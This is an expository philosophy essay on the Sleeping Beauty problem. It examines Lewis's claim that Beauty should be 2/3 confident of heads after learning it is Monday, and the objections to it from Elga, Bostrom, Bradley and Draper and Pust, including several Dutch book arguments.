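# Lewis's inadmissible-evidence defence of the 2/3 Monday credence in the Sleeping Beauty problem

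## The Sleeping Beauty experiment and Elga's argument from a fair coin, 1980–2000

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability about how confident a person should be that a coin lands heads when the coin determines how many times she wakes up and she cannot tell one waking from another. Arnold Zuboff described cases of this kind in unpublished work, and Robert Stalnaker, who learned of them from that work, gave the problem its name. The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a version in 1997 and argued for each of two answers without choosing between them. Philosophers began to discuss the problem seriously after Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued that the answer is 1/3.

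David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. He also accepted the consequence that once Beauty learns it is Monday, she should be 2/3 confident of heads, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe. Lewis's defence of the 2/3 figure rests on a proviso that he attached to his own rule about chance in 1980.

### The experiment

In Lewis's telling, researchers explain the whole plan to Beauty on Sunday and then put her to sleep. They wake her briefly on Monday, without at first saying what day it is, and a little later tell her that it is Monday. Then they erase her memory of the waking and she goes back to sleep. If a fair coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday; if it lands tails, they wake her on Tuesday as well, and she cannot distinguish that waking from the first. Beauty is perfectly rational and remembers the plan. How confident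 should she be of heads when she has just woken, before anyone mentions the day?

Lewis added the announcement. Elga only considers what Beauty should believe if she learns that it is Monday. He also remarks that the puzzle does not need a real amnesia drug, because Beauty only has to believe the story about the drug.

The researchers can toss the coin before they first wake Beauty, or they can wake her on Monday and toss it that night. They don't need the result until Tuesday, because Monday goes the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails. Elga therefore holds that Beauty's confidence on waking should not depend on which method they use. Lewis agreed, as Bostrom (2006) points out in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*. If the toss is on Monday night, then once Beauty learns that it is Monday, she knows that the coin has not yet been tossed.

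### Credence and self-location

Philosophers of probability use "credence" for a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance is an objective feature of the coin and how someone tosses it. A fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, whatever anyone believes.

Beauty's uncertainty on waking is partly about the coin and partly about herself. Lewis's 1979 story of two gods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reprints, isolates the second kind. The gods know every fact about the world they live in. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts, and neither knows which he is. They lack knowledge of their own place in the world, and evidence that would supply it is centred evidence. The news that today is Monday is also centred evidence. Beauty knew on Sunday that the researchers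 would wake her on Monday, but when she woke she did not know that it was Monday.

Elga divides the possibilities that she faces on waking into three:

- H1: the coin lands heads, and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails, and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails, and it is Tuesday.

T1 and T2 belong to the same possible course of events and differ only in which day it is. If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so her credence in heads on waking is her credence in H1.

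Write P− for her credences on Sunday, P for her credences when she has just woken on Monday, and P+ for her credences just after the researchers tell her the day. Nobody disputes that P−(Heads) is 1/2. The usual rule for moving from one set of credences to the next is conditionalization: on learning E, and nothing else, a person should adopt as her new credence in A her old credence in A given E, that is, her old credence in A and E together divided by her old credence in E. The Monday news amounts to "H1 or T1". If Beauty conditionalizes on it, then

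P+(Heads) = P(H1 | H1 or T1) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)).

The earlier step, from P− to P, is less straightforward. Conditionalization can take a person from doubt to certainty but not back, and on Sunday Beauty is certain that it is Sunday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the everyday example of a professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon. The professor has to give up that certainty as the morning goes on, but the rule provides no way to do so. Philosophers now widely agree that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented for beliefs of this sort, but they agree much less about how. The Monday news does not raise this difficulty, because Beauty then goes from not knowing the day to knowing it.

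Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, sorts the published answers into three camps. Thirders are the majority. Lewisian halfers include Lewis and, more recently, Bradley and Schwarz. Ackermans counts Bostrom, Briggs, Meacham and Pust among the double halfers.

| Camp | Heads on Sunday (P−) | Heads on waking (P) | Heads after the Monday news (P+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirders | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
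| Lewisian halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Of the two kinds of halfer, the Lewisian halfer conditionalizes on the Monday news in the ordinary way, and the double halfer does not.

### The Principal Principle

Most people would say that if you know a coin is fair, you should be 1/2 confident that it will land heads. In 1980 Lewis tried to state the general rule behind that judgement in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, using a questionnaire. In the first case, you are sure that a coin due to be tossed at noon is fair, and you know nothing else relevant. In the second, you also know that the coin has an off-centre weight, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about nine times in ten, yet you somehow remain sure that the chance this time is 50%. Lewis answers that you should be 50% confident of heads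 in both cases, because such evidence bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance, and you are already sure of the chance.

Lewis then supposes that it is afternoon. You are still just as sure that the chance of heads just before noon was 50%, but a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. Your credence in heads should now be close to 100%. The witness's report is direct evidence of the outcome and gives no information about how the coin was weighted. Lewis calls evidence like the record of past tosses admissible and evidence like the witness's report inadmissible.

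The last question is about someone who is unsure of the chance. If they give 27% credence to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%, their credence in the outcome should be the average of the three chances with those weights, which is 62%.

The Principal Principle is Lewis's generalization from these answers. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, t any time, and X the proposition that the chance of A at t is x. Let E be any proposition that is compatible with X and admissible at t. Then

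C(A given X and E) = x.

E can be a person's total evidence. If E is admissible and makes her certain that the chance of A is x, her credence in A should also be x. The "initial" function is the credence function she would have before receiving any evidence, which no human being has ever had. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, suggests that a reasonable person's beliefs need only look as though she had started from such a function and conditionalized on everything she has learned since.

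The strength of the principle depends on how much information is admissible. Lewis observes that the principle is empty if no information is admissible and contradicts itself if all information is. He nevertheless has "no definition of admissibility to offer". He instead describes admissible information as affecting credence about outcomes entirely through credence about their chances, and he names two sorts of information that generally fit this description.

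Historical information, meaning anything wholly about particular matters of fact up to time t, is as a rule admissible at t. This includes every detail of the coin, the tosser and the surroundings, however hard it would be to find out. Information about how chances depend on history is also admissible, such as the hypothesis that any coin built in a certain way would be fair, and so are combinations of the two kinds. But information about what the chances will be later can be inadmissible. Suppose you enter a labyrinth at eleven o'clock, choosing your turns by coin toss, with a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. If someone tells you at the entrance that your chance will have dropped to 26% by half past eleven, she has revealed that your early tosses will go badly.

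Lewis includes the words "as a rule" because the past might contain seers who know how chance processes will turn out, or time travellers who have watched tomorrow's tosses. A fact about the past, such as what a seer said last week, could then reveal information about the future. Lewis concedes this but proceeds as if history were always admissible, though he used the example of a prophet again in 2001. Bostrom takes oracles and time travel to be the reason for the whole proviso. This is a slightly narrow reading of the 1980 paper, whose main example is an ordinary witness reporting a toss that has already happened. For a future toss, however, the paper gives only exotic sources like these.

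Lewis's 1980 paper does not settle whether "today is Monday" is admissible. His test for whether a proposition is about history compares whole possible worlds. If two worlds match up to the time in question, the proposition must be true at both or false at both. The test does not apply to "today is Monday", which is true on one day and false on the next within a single world. Lewis remarks that a fully general treatment would replace worlds with something like centred worlds, meaning worlds with a particular person and time picked out, but says that he will ignore the complication.

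Lewis's looser description does not decide the matter by itself either. Briggs notes that Lewis later treated admissibility as relative to the proposition at issue. For example, information about tomorrow's rain in London may be admissible with respect to a lottery draw, but it is plainly inadmissible with respect to the rain itself. The answer therefore depends on whether the Monday news bears on this coin's landing heads other than through the chance, and thirders and Lewisian halfers disagree about that.

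### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga opens with two quick answers and attaches "of course!" to both. The first is 1/2, because Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and waking tells her nothing new, since she knew all along that she would wake up. The second is 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads. His considered argument for 1/3 relies on neither line of reasoning. It also doesn't involve betting, unlike an earlier analysis of a similar problem by Aumann, Hart and Perry that leads to the same number.

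Elga first supposes that Beauty, just after waking, learns that the coin lands tails. She would then know that she was in T1 or T2. The two feel the same to her, and exactly the same propositions about the world are true in both, so even a very cautious principle of indifference requires her to give them equal credence. Her credence after learning "tails" should equal her present credence given tails. Hence P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2), so P(T1) = P(T2).

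Elga next considers Monday, stipulating that the coin is tossed after the Monday waking and that Beauty knows this. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know that she was in H1 or T1, and her credence in H1 would be her credence that a fair coin, soon to be tossed, will land heads. Elga says this credence ought to be 1/2, and that it is irrelevant that she will be woken again if and only if the coin lands tails. By the same reasoning as before, P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and so P(H1) = P(T1).

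Beauty therefore has equal credence in all three situations. Since the three credences add up to 1, each is 1/3, and her credence in heads on waking is 1/3.

Elga acknowledges that this result is odd. Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world and has suffered no mental mishap (the drug comes later). He explains that her location in time has become relevant to how the coin landed. Her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday. She gives Monday 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so her overall credence in heads is the weighted average, 1/3. He also acknowledges that this conflicts with Reflection, the principle that one's credence now should match the credence one expects to hold later.

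Elga gives very little support for the step about Monday, which Lewis would later attack. He appeals only to the coin's fairness and the fact that it has not yet been tossed, without naming the Principal Principle or citing Lewis's 1980 paper. Lewis, in his reply, suggested the principle as the premise's likely source. Bostrom, setting out the argument line by line, labels this step "By appeal to intuition" and mentions the Principal Principle as possible support. That support looks natural because of the stipulation about timing. Beauty knows that a fair coin yet to be tossed has a 1/2 chance of heads. If the coin had already landed, its chance of heads would be 1 or 0, since the past is no longer chancy on Lewis's 1980 account, and she could not read her credence directly off its present chance.

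Anyone who answers 1/2 on waking must reject some step of the argument. If P(H1) is 1/2, then T1 and T2 share the remaining half, and P(T1) is less than 1/2 as long as Beauty thinks it might be Tuesday. P(H1) divided by P(H1) + P(T1) is then more than 1/2, so, as Ackermans explains, a halfer who conditionalizes on the Monday news must become more confident of heads than of tails. Double halfers avoid this result by refusing to conditionalize on that news. A halfer who does conditionalize has Beauty favouring heads on a coin she knows is fair and has not yet been tossed, and must explain why this does not violate the Principal Principle.

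## Lewis's reply in 2001: how he reaches 2/3 and why he sets the chance rule aside

Lewis and Elga agree about most of the problem. Both hold that Beauty should give T1 and T2 equal credence when she wakes, that she should conditionalize on the news that it is Monday, and that waking gives her no new information about what the world as a whole is like. Lewis reaches a different answer by adding the premise that only new relevant evidence changes a rational person's credence, and that the evidence Beauty gets by waking is not relevant to heads or tails.

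### From the premise to 2/3

If waking is irrelevant to the coin, Beauty's credence in heads is still 1/2 when she wakes. She wakes only once if the coin lands heads, so P(H1) = 1/2. The other half goes to tails, and T1 and T2 share it equally, so P(T1) = P(T2) = 1/4. Her credence that it is Monday is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and when the researchers tell her the day,

P+(Heads) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

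When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, a tails possibility to which she had given a quarter of her credence. Since the news rules out no heads possibility, heads is now twice as probable as tails.

The rest of the argument is arithmetic, so its soundness depends on the premise. Hawley (2010), in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, defends a version of the premise's first half, called "inertia". If your faculties stay in order and you neither gain nor lose relevant evidence, your degree of belief should stay the same. For example, someone who rationally believes on Monday that a suspect is guilty should be just as confident on Tuesday if nothing relevant has turned up. Beauty forgets nothing between Sunday night and Monday morning.

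For the second half, Hawley quotes the philosopher Roger White, who writes that "it is no news to her when she finds herself awake". *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) makes the same point with Bayes' theorem. Beauty is certain to wake at some point whether the coin lands heads or tails, so P(Wake | Heads) and P(Wake) are both 1. Her credence in heads given that she wakes is therefore (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

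Thirders can deny either half. Elga in effect denies the first, since he lets Beauty's credence fall to 1/3 while admitting that she has learned nothing new. According to Hawley, few other thirders want to go that far. Karlander and Spectre, in *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday*, keep a principle much like inertia and deny the second half instead. They argue that Beauty learns that the present day is one of the days on which the researchers wake her. She could not have learned this on Sunday, because she could not yet refer to the later day as "this day".

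Karlander and Spectre support this with a variant in which Beauty is awake on both days, without knowing which is which. A bell rings at six o'clock on Monday however the coin lands, and at six on Tuesday only if it lands tails. Before six she gives each day 1/2. The bell is certain to ring if it is Monday and has probability 1/2 of ringing if it is Tuesday, so her credence that it will ring is 3/4. When she hears it, her credence in tails should be (1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for heads. They say that waking works the same way as the bell.

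A Lewisian can accept the 1/3 in the bell case and deny that the two cases are alike, because Beauty could have been awake at six o'clock and heard no bell, whereas she can never observe a day that she sleeps through. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, treats this as a selection effect, like the one in Arthur Eddington's fishing net example. If the net cannot hold anything shorter than six inches, a catch of long fish is no evidence that the lake contains only long fish. Similarly, Beauty can only find herself on a waking day, and there was bound to be at least one. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, rejects Bradley's treatment, and Bostrom objects that Lewis gives no reason for counting the Monday news as evidence while refusing to count waking. I think most people new to the problem would accept Lewis's premise, at least until they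 see its consequences.

### The condition for a Monday credence of 1/2

Karlander and Spectre show that the trouble with the Monday credence is not peculiar to Lewis's numbers. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Heads | Monday) = P(Monday | Heads) × P(Heads) / P(Monday).

If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so P(Monday | Heads) is 1 and the right-hand side reduces to P(Heads) / P(Monday). This equals 1/2 only if P(Monday) is twice P(Heads). Elga's values satisfy this condition, since he assigns 2/3 to Monday and 1/3 to heads. Lewis assigns 3/4 to Monday and 1/2 to heads, so his Beauty's credence in heads is above 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday.

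A halfer could meet the condition only by setting P(Monday) to 1, as Hawley does. He argues that Beauty should be certain that it is Monday whenever she wakes during the experiment. The amnesia makes her Tuesday beliefs match her Monday ones, so she cannot be certain of the truth on both days. His policy at least ensures that she is always right on Monday.

| | Heads on waking | P(T1) | P(T2) | P(Monday) | Heads after the Monday news |
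|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Hawley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Hawley's way out has a serious drawback. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on Tuesday certain of a falsehood, even though the researchers warned her that this might happen. Lewis could not have taken this way out in any case, because he accepted Elga's equal division of credence between T1 and T2.

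### Whose premise has to go

Elga assumes that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 after she learns it is Monday, and derives a credence of 1/3 on waking. Lewis assumes 1/2 on waking and derives 2/3 after she learns it is Monday. Both arguments are valid given what the two agree on, but their conclusions conflict, so Lewis concludes that each must reject the other's premise.

These arguments alone would not settle the dispute, since Elga could cite his as proof that waking changes Beauty's credence, and Lewis could cite his as proof that the Monday credence is not 1/2. But Lewis claims to have an independent reason for rejecting Elga's premise. He takes that premise to rest on the Principal Principle, and he argues that the principle does not apply because Beauty has inadmissible evidence.

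### The prophet and the Monday news

Lewis imagines a prophet whose record of success is so extraordinary that we have to take seriously the idea that he is getting news from the future. The prophet seldom says outright what will happen. More often he advises people how confident to be, and sometimes his advice differs from the known chances. If his record is good enough, Lewis says, we should follow his advice and disregard the chances.

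Lewis then argues that when the researchers tell Beauty it is Monday, she gets centred evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it". The phrase is easiest to understand if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. T2 then comes after the toss, so when Beauty wakes, she thinks she may already be in that later period. Learning that it is Monday rules this out.

Lewis adds that this evidence is new, since Beauty did not have it when she woke, and relevant, since it raises her credence in heads by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. Elga cannot object to the size of the increase, because on his view the news also raises her credence by 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2. Lewis concludes that the proviso applies, and that Beauty can be 2/3 confident of heads without violating the Principal Principle.

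He admits that this is a "novel and surprising" use of the proviso. It goes beyond his 1980 examples, in which the informant knows something about how the chance process turns out. The researchers who tell Beauty the day need not know anything about how the coin will land.

### Relevant evidence can be admissible

Lewis infers from the relevance of the Monday news that it is inadmissible. This does not follow on his own 1980 account, under which the record of a coin's past tosses is admissible even though it is relevant to how the coin will land next.

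The figure of 1/6 does not help decide which kind of evidence the Monday news is. Monday is certain if the coin lands heads and has probability 1/2 if it lands tails, so the news doubles the odds on heads, from 1:2 to 1:1 for Elga's Beauty and from 1:1 to 2:1 for Lewis's. Elga and Lewis agree about how strongly the news favours heads but disagree about where Beauty starts, so the same news moves Elga's Beauty to the coin's even chance and Lewis's Beauty away from it.

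A calculation that neither man makes shows the difference between them. It uses Lewis's rule that someone unsure of the chance should set her credence to the weighted average of the chances she thinks possible. Suppose that the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, and that Beauty has just woken. The present chance of heads is 1/2 if it is Monday, and 0 if it is Tuesday, because the coin has then already landed tails. Elga's Beauty has credence 2/3 that it is Monday, so her average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is also her credence in heads. Learning that it is Monday raises both to 1/2. On Elga's view, then, the news affects her credence in heads entirely by changing her beliefs about the present chance, as admissible evidence should. Lewis's Beauty has credence 3/4 that it is Monday, so her average is 3/8, but her credence in heads is 1/2, which means she has already departed from the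 average before anyone tells her the day.

A Lewisian can fairly reply that the 1980 principle is about the chance at a stated time, and that Lewis set aside centred propositions such as "the chance is now 1/2". The calculation also depends on when the researchers toss the coin. If they toss it on Sunday night, the present chance of heads is 1 or 0 from then on, and averaging gives back the credence in heads Beauty already has. Yet Lewis and Elga agree that the time of the toss should make no difference.

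A defender of Lewis can also argue more directly that Beauty's news is inadmissible. She was sure all along that the coin was fair, and her credence in heads was 1/2 when she woke. Learning that it was Monday raised it to 2/3 without giving her any reason to doubt the coin, so the news must bear on the outcome in some other way. This reasoning is sound if her credence on waking was 1/2. But that is Lewis's own premise, and he had promised a reason for rejecting Elga's premise that did not rely on it.

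Bostrom concludes that what counts as admissible evidence in the Sleeping Beauty problem "must emerge from its solution" and cannot be assumed at the outset. This weakens Elga's position as well as Lewis's, because Elga cannot just assume that the Monday news is admissible. Bostrom also gives Lewis some support. On Lewis's theory, chances concisely summarize patterns in what happens in the world. They are not meant to summarize facts about who or when one is, so it would not be surprising if centred evidence sometimes bore on an outcome in a way that the chances leave out. Lewis could therefore be right about the Monday news, though this does not show that he is.

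### News that comes whether the coin lands heads or tails

The comparison with the prophet has a weakness of its own, which Lewis does not discuss. A prophet is worth listening to because what he says varies with what is going to happen. Suppose he says "heads" before 90% of the tosses that land heads and only 10% of those that land tails. The researchers, by contrast, say "it is Monday" before every toss, however it is going to land. If they ran the experiment a thousand times, heads would follow about 500 of the thousand announcements.

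Beauty also knows on Sunday that the announcement is coming. Because the announcement rules out no possible course of events, the "Halfer Rule" that *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2016) criticizes would leave her credence at 1/2. By contrast, nobody can know in advance that a prophet will say "heads" without already having a reason to expect heads.

The best Lewisian reply is that Beauty foresaw on Sunday that the researchers would wake her on Monday and tell her the day, but she learned that the present waking was the Monday one only when they told her. Bradley stresses that something can be true without your learning it. For example, 12:30 may pass while you are asleep, and you may wake to find that it is 12:31.

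One of his urn examples has the right structure. If a fair coin lands heads, someone puts one small ball in an urn, and if it lands tails, one small ball and one large one. You then shake out a ball at random, and it is small. The urn was certain to contain a small ball, but the probability of drawing it was 1 if the coin landed heads and 1/2 if it landed tails. Your credence in heads should therefore rise from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is Lewis's figure for Beauty.

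The urn example answers the objection that something bound to be true either way cannot be evidence for heads. It defends the comparison with prophecy less well. In a thousand runs of the urn, you would draw a small ball about 750 times, and the coin would have landed heads in about 500 of those runs, or two thirds. When the coin lands tails, you sometimes draw the large ball and never see the small one. But Beauty goes through both wakings when the coin lands tails, so she hears the Monday news in every run. Bradley himself says that selection is only a metaphor in cases of self-location, and that the probabilities involved are subjective.

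The Lewisian can accept this difference and insist that Beauty must reason from what she knew when she woke, which did not include the day. But this makes her position after the announcement very odd. On Sunday she knew what day it was and that the researchers had yet to toss a fair coin. On Monday afternoon she again knows both, and she has lost no memories. Yet Lewis has to say that she should be more confident of heads than she was on Sunday, because for a time in between she did not know whether it was Monday or Tuesday.

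## Objections from Bostrom and from Draper and Pust, 2007–2008

Bostrom, whose paper appeared online in 2006 and in print in 2007, agrees with Lewis about the Principal Principle but not about the Monday credence. He grants that centred evidence can be inadmissible, so he does not think the fairness of the coin is enough to refute the 2/3 credence. Instead, he works out what else someone who reasons like Lewis would have to believe.

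Bostrom says that he made a similar point about admissibility independently in 2001, and *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) does contain it. Joe, an amateur scientist, is the only observer who has existed so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a chance of 1/10. Any digit except 0 will trigger a machine that makes ten thousand clones of him. A 0 will destroy the machine, and Joe will be the only observer who ever exists. Bostrom assumes in this paper that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers who ever exist. On that assumption, Joe was certain to be first if he is the only observer, but had a 1 in 10,001 chance of being first if the clones will be made. His credence in 0 should therefore be about 99.9%, although he knows that the chance is 10%. Bostrom says that Joe does not violate the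 Principal Principle, because information about his own place among the observers is inadmissible.

Joe's reasoning has the same form as Beauty's after she learns that it is Monday. Each finds out that they are at the start of a series that might continue, and concludes that it probably will not. In 2001 Bostrom called such results "deeply counterintuitive" and suggested looking for a version of his assumption that avoids them. By 2007 he thought that Beauty, at least, should not reason this way.

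### Whether waking is evidence too

Lewis says that the Monday news is evidence about the future, namely that Beauty is not now in it. Bostrom replies that waking gives her evidence of the same kind. Lewis allows that the researchers could toss the coin just before they wake her on Monday. In that case, if "the future" means the period after the toss, Beauty learns on waking that she is now in it, which she was not on Sunday. Bostrom says that thirders are free to reject Lewis's credence of 1/2 on waking unless there is an explanation of why only the Monday news bears on the coin.

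Bradley's (2007) dissertation, *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, defends Lewis's figures and distinguishes two kinds of learning. In the first, a rider at the start of a rollercoaster can see the top of the loop and is certain to reach it. On getting there, the rider learns "I am now at the top", but never doubted that this moment would come. Bradley holds that learning of this kind should not change the rider's credence about what the world is like. In the second, someone who is unsure where they are finds out, which rules out a possibility, so they should conditionalize. Beauty's waking is like reaching the top of the loop, while learning that it is Monday is like finding out where she is.

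This difference answers the charge that Lewis is being arbitrary. But the comparison with the ride is imperfect, because you know where you are throughout the ride, whereas Beauty knows what day it is on Sunday but wakes up not knowing. Bradley words his principle to cover losing centred beliefs as well as gaining them, but thirders who think Beauty's new uncertainty about the day bears on the coin will not accept that extension.

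### A million wakings and ten heads

Lewis's figure of 2/3 is the mildest case of a general formula. If tails leads to n wakings and heads to one, a Lewisian halfer's credence in heads after the Monday news is n/(n + 1). Bostrom's Extreme Sleeping Beauty makes n very large. If the coin lands tails, the researchers wake Beauty on Monday and on a million days after that, erasing her memory each time. On waking, the Lewisian gives heads 1/2 and divides the other half among 1,000,001 tails wakings. The Monday news rules out all but one of those, so

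P+(Heads) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2,000,002) = 1,000,001/1,000,002.

She is now almost certain that a fair coin will land heads, even if nobody has tossed it. Thirders have the opposite problem on waking, when their credence in heads is 1/1,000,002. Bostrom counts this against them, but their credence returns to 1/2 when they learn it is Monday.

In his next case, Beauty the High Roller, someone offers Beauty a bet on ten tosses of a fair coin an hour after she wakes on Monday. If all ten land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. If any toss lands tails, she loses $100,000, and the researchers keep waking her, with amnesia in between, for a total of a million days. Nobody offers her a bet on the later days, so she knows that it is Monday.

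The chance of ten heads is 1/1,024. But Monday is certain to be the day of her waking if she wins, and has probability of only one in a million if she loses. By Lewis's method her credence in ten heads is therefore

(1/1,024) / (1/1,024 + (1,023/1,024) × (1/1,000,000)) ≈ 0.999.

The bet is worth about $897 to her by that credence. (Bostrom gives 99.8% and $798, because he puts the probability of Monday at 2/1,000,002 if she loses, but the difference does not affect his argument.) The bet has an expected loss of about $99,900 by the known chances. Bostrom imagines Lewis's ghost appearing to recommend the bet, and says that Beauty would be crazy to listen.

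Beauty bets only once however the coins land. Halfers therefore cannot reply, as they often can to betting arguments, that tails makes her bet more than once and so the odds she should accept differ from her credence. If 1,024 Beauties followed the ghost's advice, about one would win $1,000 and the rest would lose $100,000 each. A Lewisian can still insist that each had the right credence given what she knew when she woke, but must then either recommend the bet or explain why Beauty should ignore her own credences when deciding.

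Even Schwarz (2025), whose *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* gives a new argument for Lewis's 2/3, says in a note that this argument does not support halfing in the High Roller. He likens the case to a variant in which the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. Yet in the High Roller, as in the original problem, the number of wakings depends on the tosses, so it is hard to see how the two differ except in the size of the numbers.

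### Bostrom's hybrid model

Bostrom rejects the thirder view because he thinks that thirders favour any hypothesis on which there are many wakings like the present one. He compares them to a "presumptuous philosopher" who learns that physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom keeps Lewis's credence of 1/2 on waking to avoid this result. He also wants the credence to be 1/2 after the Monday news, so that Beauty avoids the High Roller's bet.

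This looks like a violation of conditionalization, since before the news Beauty's credence in heads given that it is Monday is 2/3. Bostrom's solution is to divide her life more finely into "agent-parts", his term for a person during one stretch of time. H1 and T1 then mean "I am h1" and "I am t1", where h1 and t1 are the agent-parts who are awake on Monday and do not know the day. Once the researchers have told her the day, Beauty is a later agent-part who knows it, either h1m (if heads) or t1m (if tails). On Bostrom's view, she has learned "I am h1m or t1m", not "H1 or T1". She now gives H1 and T1 a credence of 0, because she is no longer h1 or t1.

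Before the news, her credence in being h1m or t1m was 0, and a probability conditional on something with probability 0 is undefined. Her old credences therefore don't determine what she should think as h1m or t1m, and she can set her credence in heads to 1/2 without contradicting them. Bostrom adds that ordinary conditionalization is a shorthand that works when moving from one agent-part to the next makes no difference to the hypothesis in question. This is usually the case, but he thinks the Sleeping Beauty problem is an exception.

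Bradley objects that the same move would work for any evidence. Whenever you learn something, you also become someone who has learned it. If that change suspends conditionalization, your earlier credences never determine what you should believe later. Bostrom gives no general rule for when the change of agent-part matters, and in Bradley's view he chooses whichever answers avoid the unwelcome thought experiments.

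Bradley also asks why Beauty's awareness that she knows the day should affect her credence in heads. It could only if she were more likely to have that awareness on one outcome than the other, but she has it on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails. These objections to Bostrom's mechanism seem right to me, but they don't answer the High Roller case, since someone can agree that the hybrid model is ad hoc and still refuse the bet.

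### Repeated runs

Bostrom agrees with thirders that the share of wakings that follow heads matters when the researchers actually repeat the experiment and Beauty cannot tell which run she is in. If she goes through the experiment in two successive weeks, with a fresh toss each week, the four sequences of tosses are equally likely but contain different numbers of wakings: two for heads-heads, three for heads-tails, three for tails-heads, and four for tails-tails. Beauty divides the 1/4 for each sequence equally among its wakings, so each waking gets 1/8 in heads-heads, 1/12 in heads-tails or tails-heads, and 1/16 in tails-tails.

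"Heads" now means that this week's coin lands heads. Both wakings in the heads-heads sequence fall in heads weeks, as does one waking in each mixed sequence, so her credence in heads on waking is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/12. Her credence that it is Monday is 17/24. Conditionalizing on Monday gives (5/12) / (17/24) = 10/17, or about 0.59. In the hybrid model, by contrast, each sequence contains two agent-parts who know that it is Monday. Half of those eight agent-parts are in heads weeks, so the credence in heads is 1/2.

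| Number of runs | Heads on waking | Heads after conditionalizing on Monday | Heads after the Monday news in the hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 10/17 | 1/2 |
| Very many | about 1/3 | about 1/2 | 1/2 |

The frequencies in a long series therefore do not refute Lewis's 2/3 for a single run. When Beauty does not know which of many runs she is in, a halfer who conditionalizes reaches almost the same credences as a thirder. However, the table also shows that Lewis's method has the odd result that Beauty's credence about this week's coin depends on whether there is an experiment in some other week, even though the two tosses are independent.

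A variant that Bostrom does not discuss poses a harder problem for the Lewisian. Suppose Beauty always knows which week it is and is unsure only of the day. She faces a new single-run problem each week, and by Lewis's premise she should be 2/3 confident of heads after every Monday announcement. If she paid 60 cents each time for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, over 3,000 weeks she would spend $1,800 and collect about $1,500.

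### A bet on Sunday and a bet on Monday

That loss is very likely but not certain. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, even though each bet is acceptable by the person's credences when she makes it. Philosophers usually take this as a sign that the credences are inconsistent with one another.

Christopher Hitchcock gave the first well-known Dutch book in this debate in 2004, to argue for 1/3. Schwarz's 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* gives an example of the type. A bookmaker sells a halfer a $65 ticket that pays $140 on tails. At each waking he also sells her a $40 ticket that pays $100 on heads. She loses $5 however the coin lands. On heads, she loses $65 on the first ticket and gains $60 on the second. On tails, she gains $75 on the first ticket but buys the second twice, losing $80.

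Schwarz argues that this does not make her irrational. He compares her to someone playing a game with a clone, in which each player does better by gambling whatever the other does, but both do worse if both gamble than if neither does. Beauty can only decide what to do at the present waking, so she should buy the ticket under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Under evidential decision theory, which favours the act that would be the best news, she should refuse, because buying now is a sign that she also buys at the other waking.

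Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, have their own doubts about Hitchcock's argument and construct a new Dutch book that avoids them. Conitzer, in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, describes it as needing only one bet on Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and one on Monday, when it is 2/3. For example, on Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails. On Monday, after learning what day it is, she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on heads. Each price is fair by her credence at the time.

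| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket on tails, for $15 | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's ticket on heads, for $20 | +$10 | −$20 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

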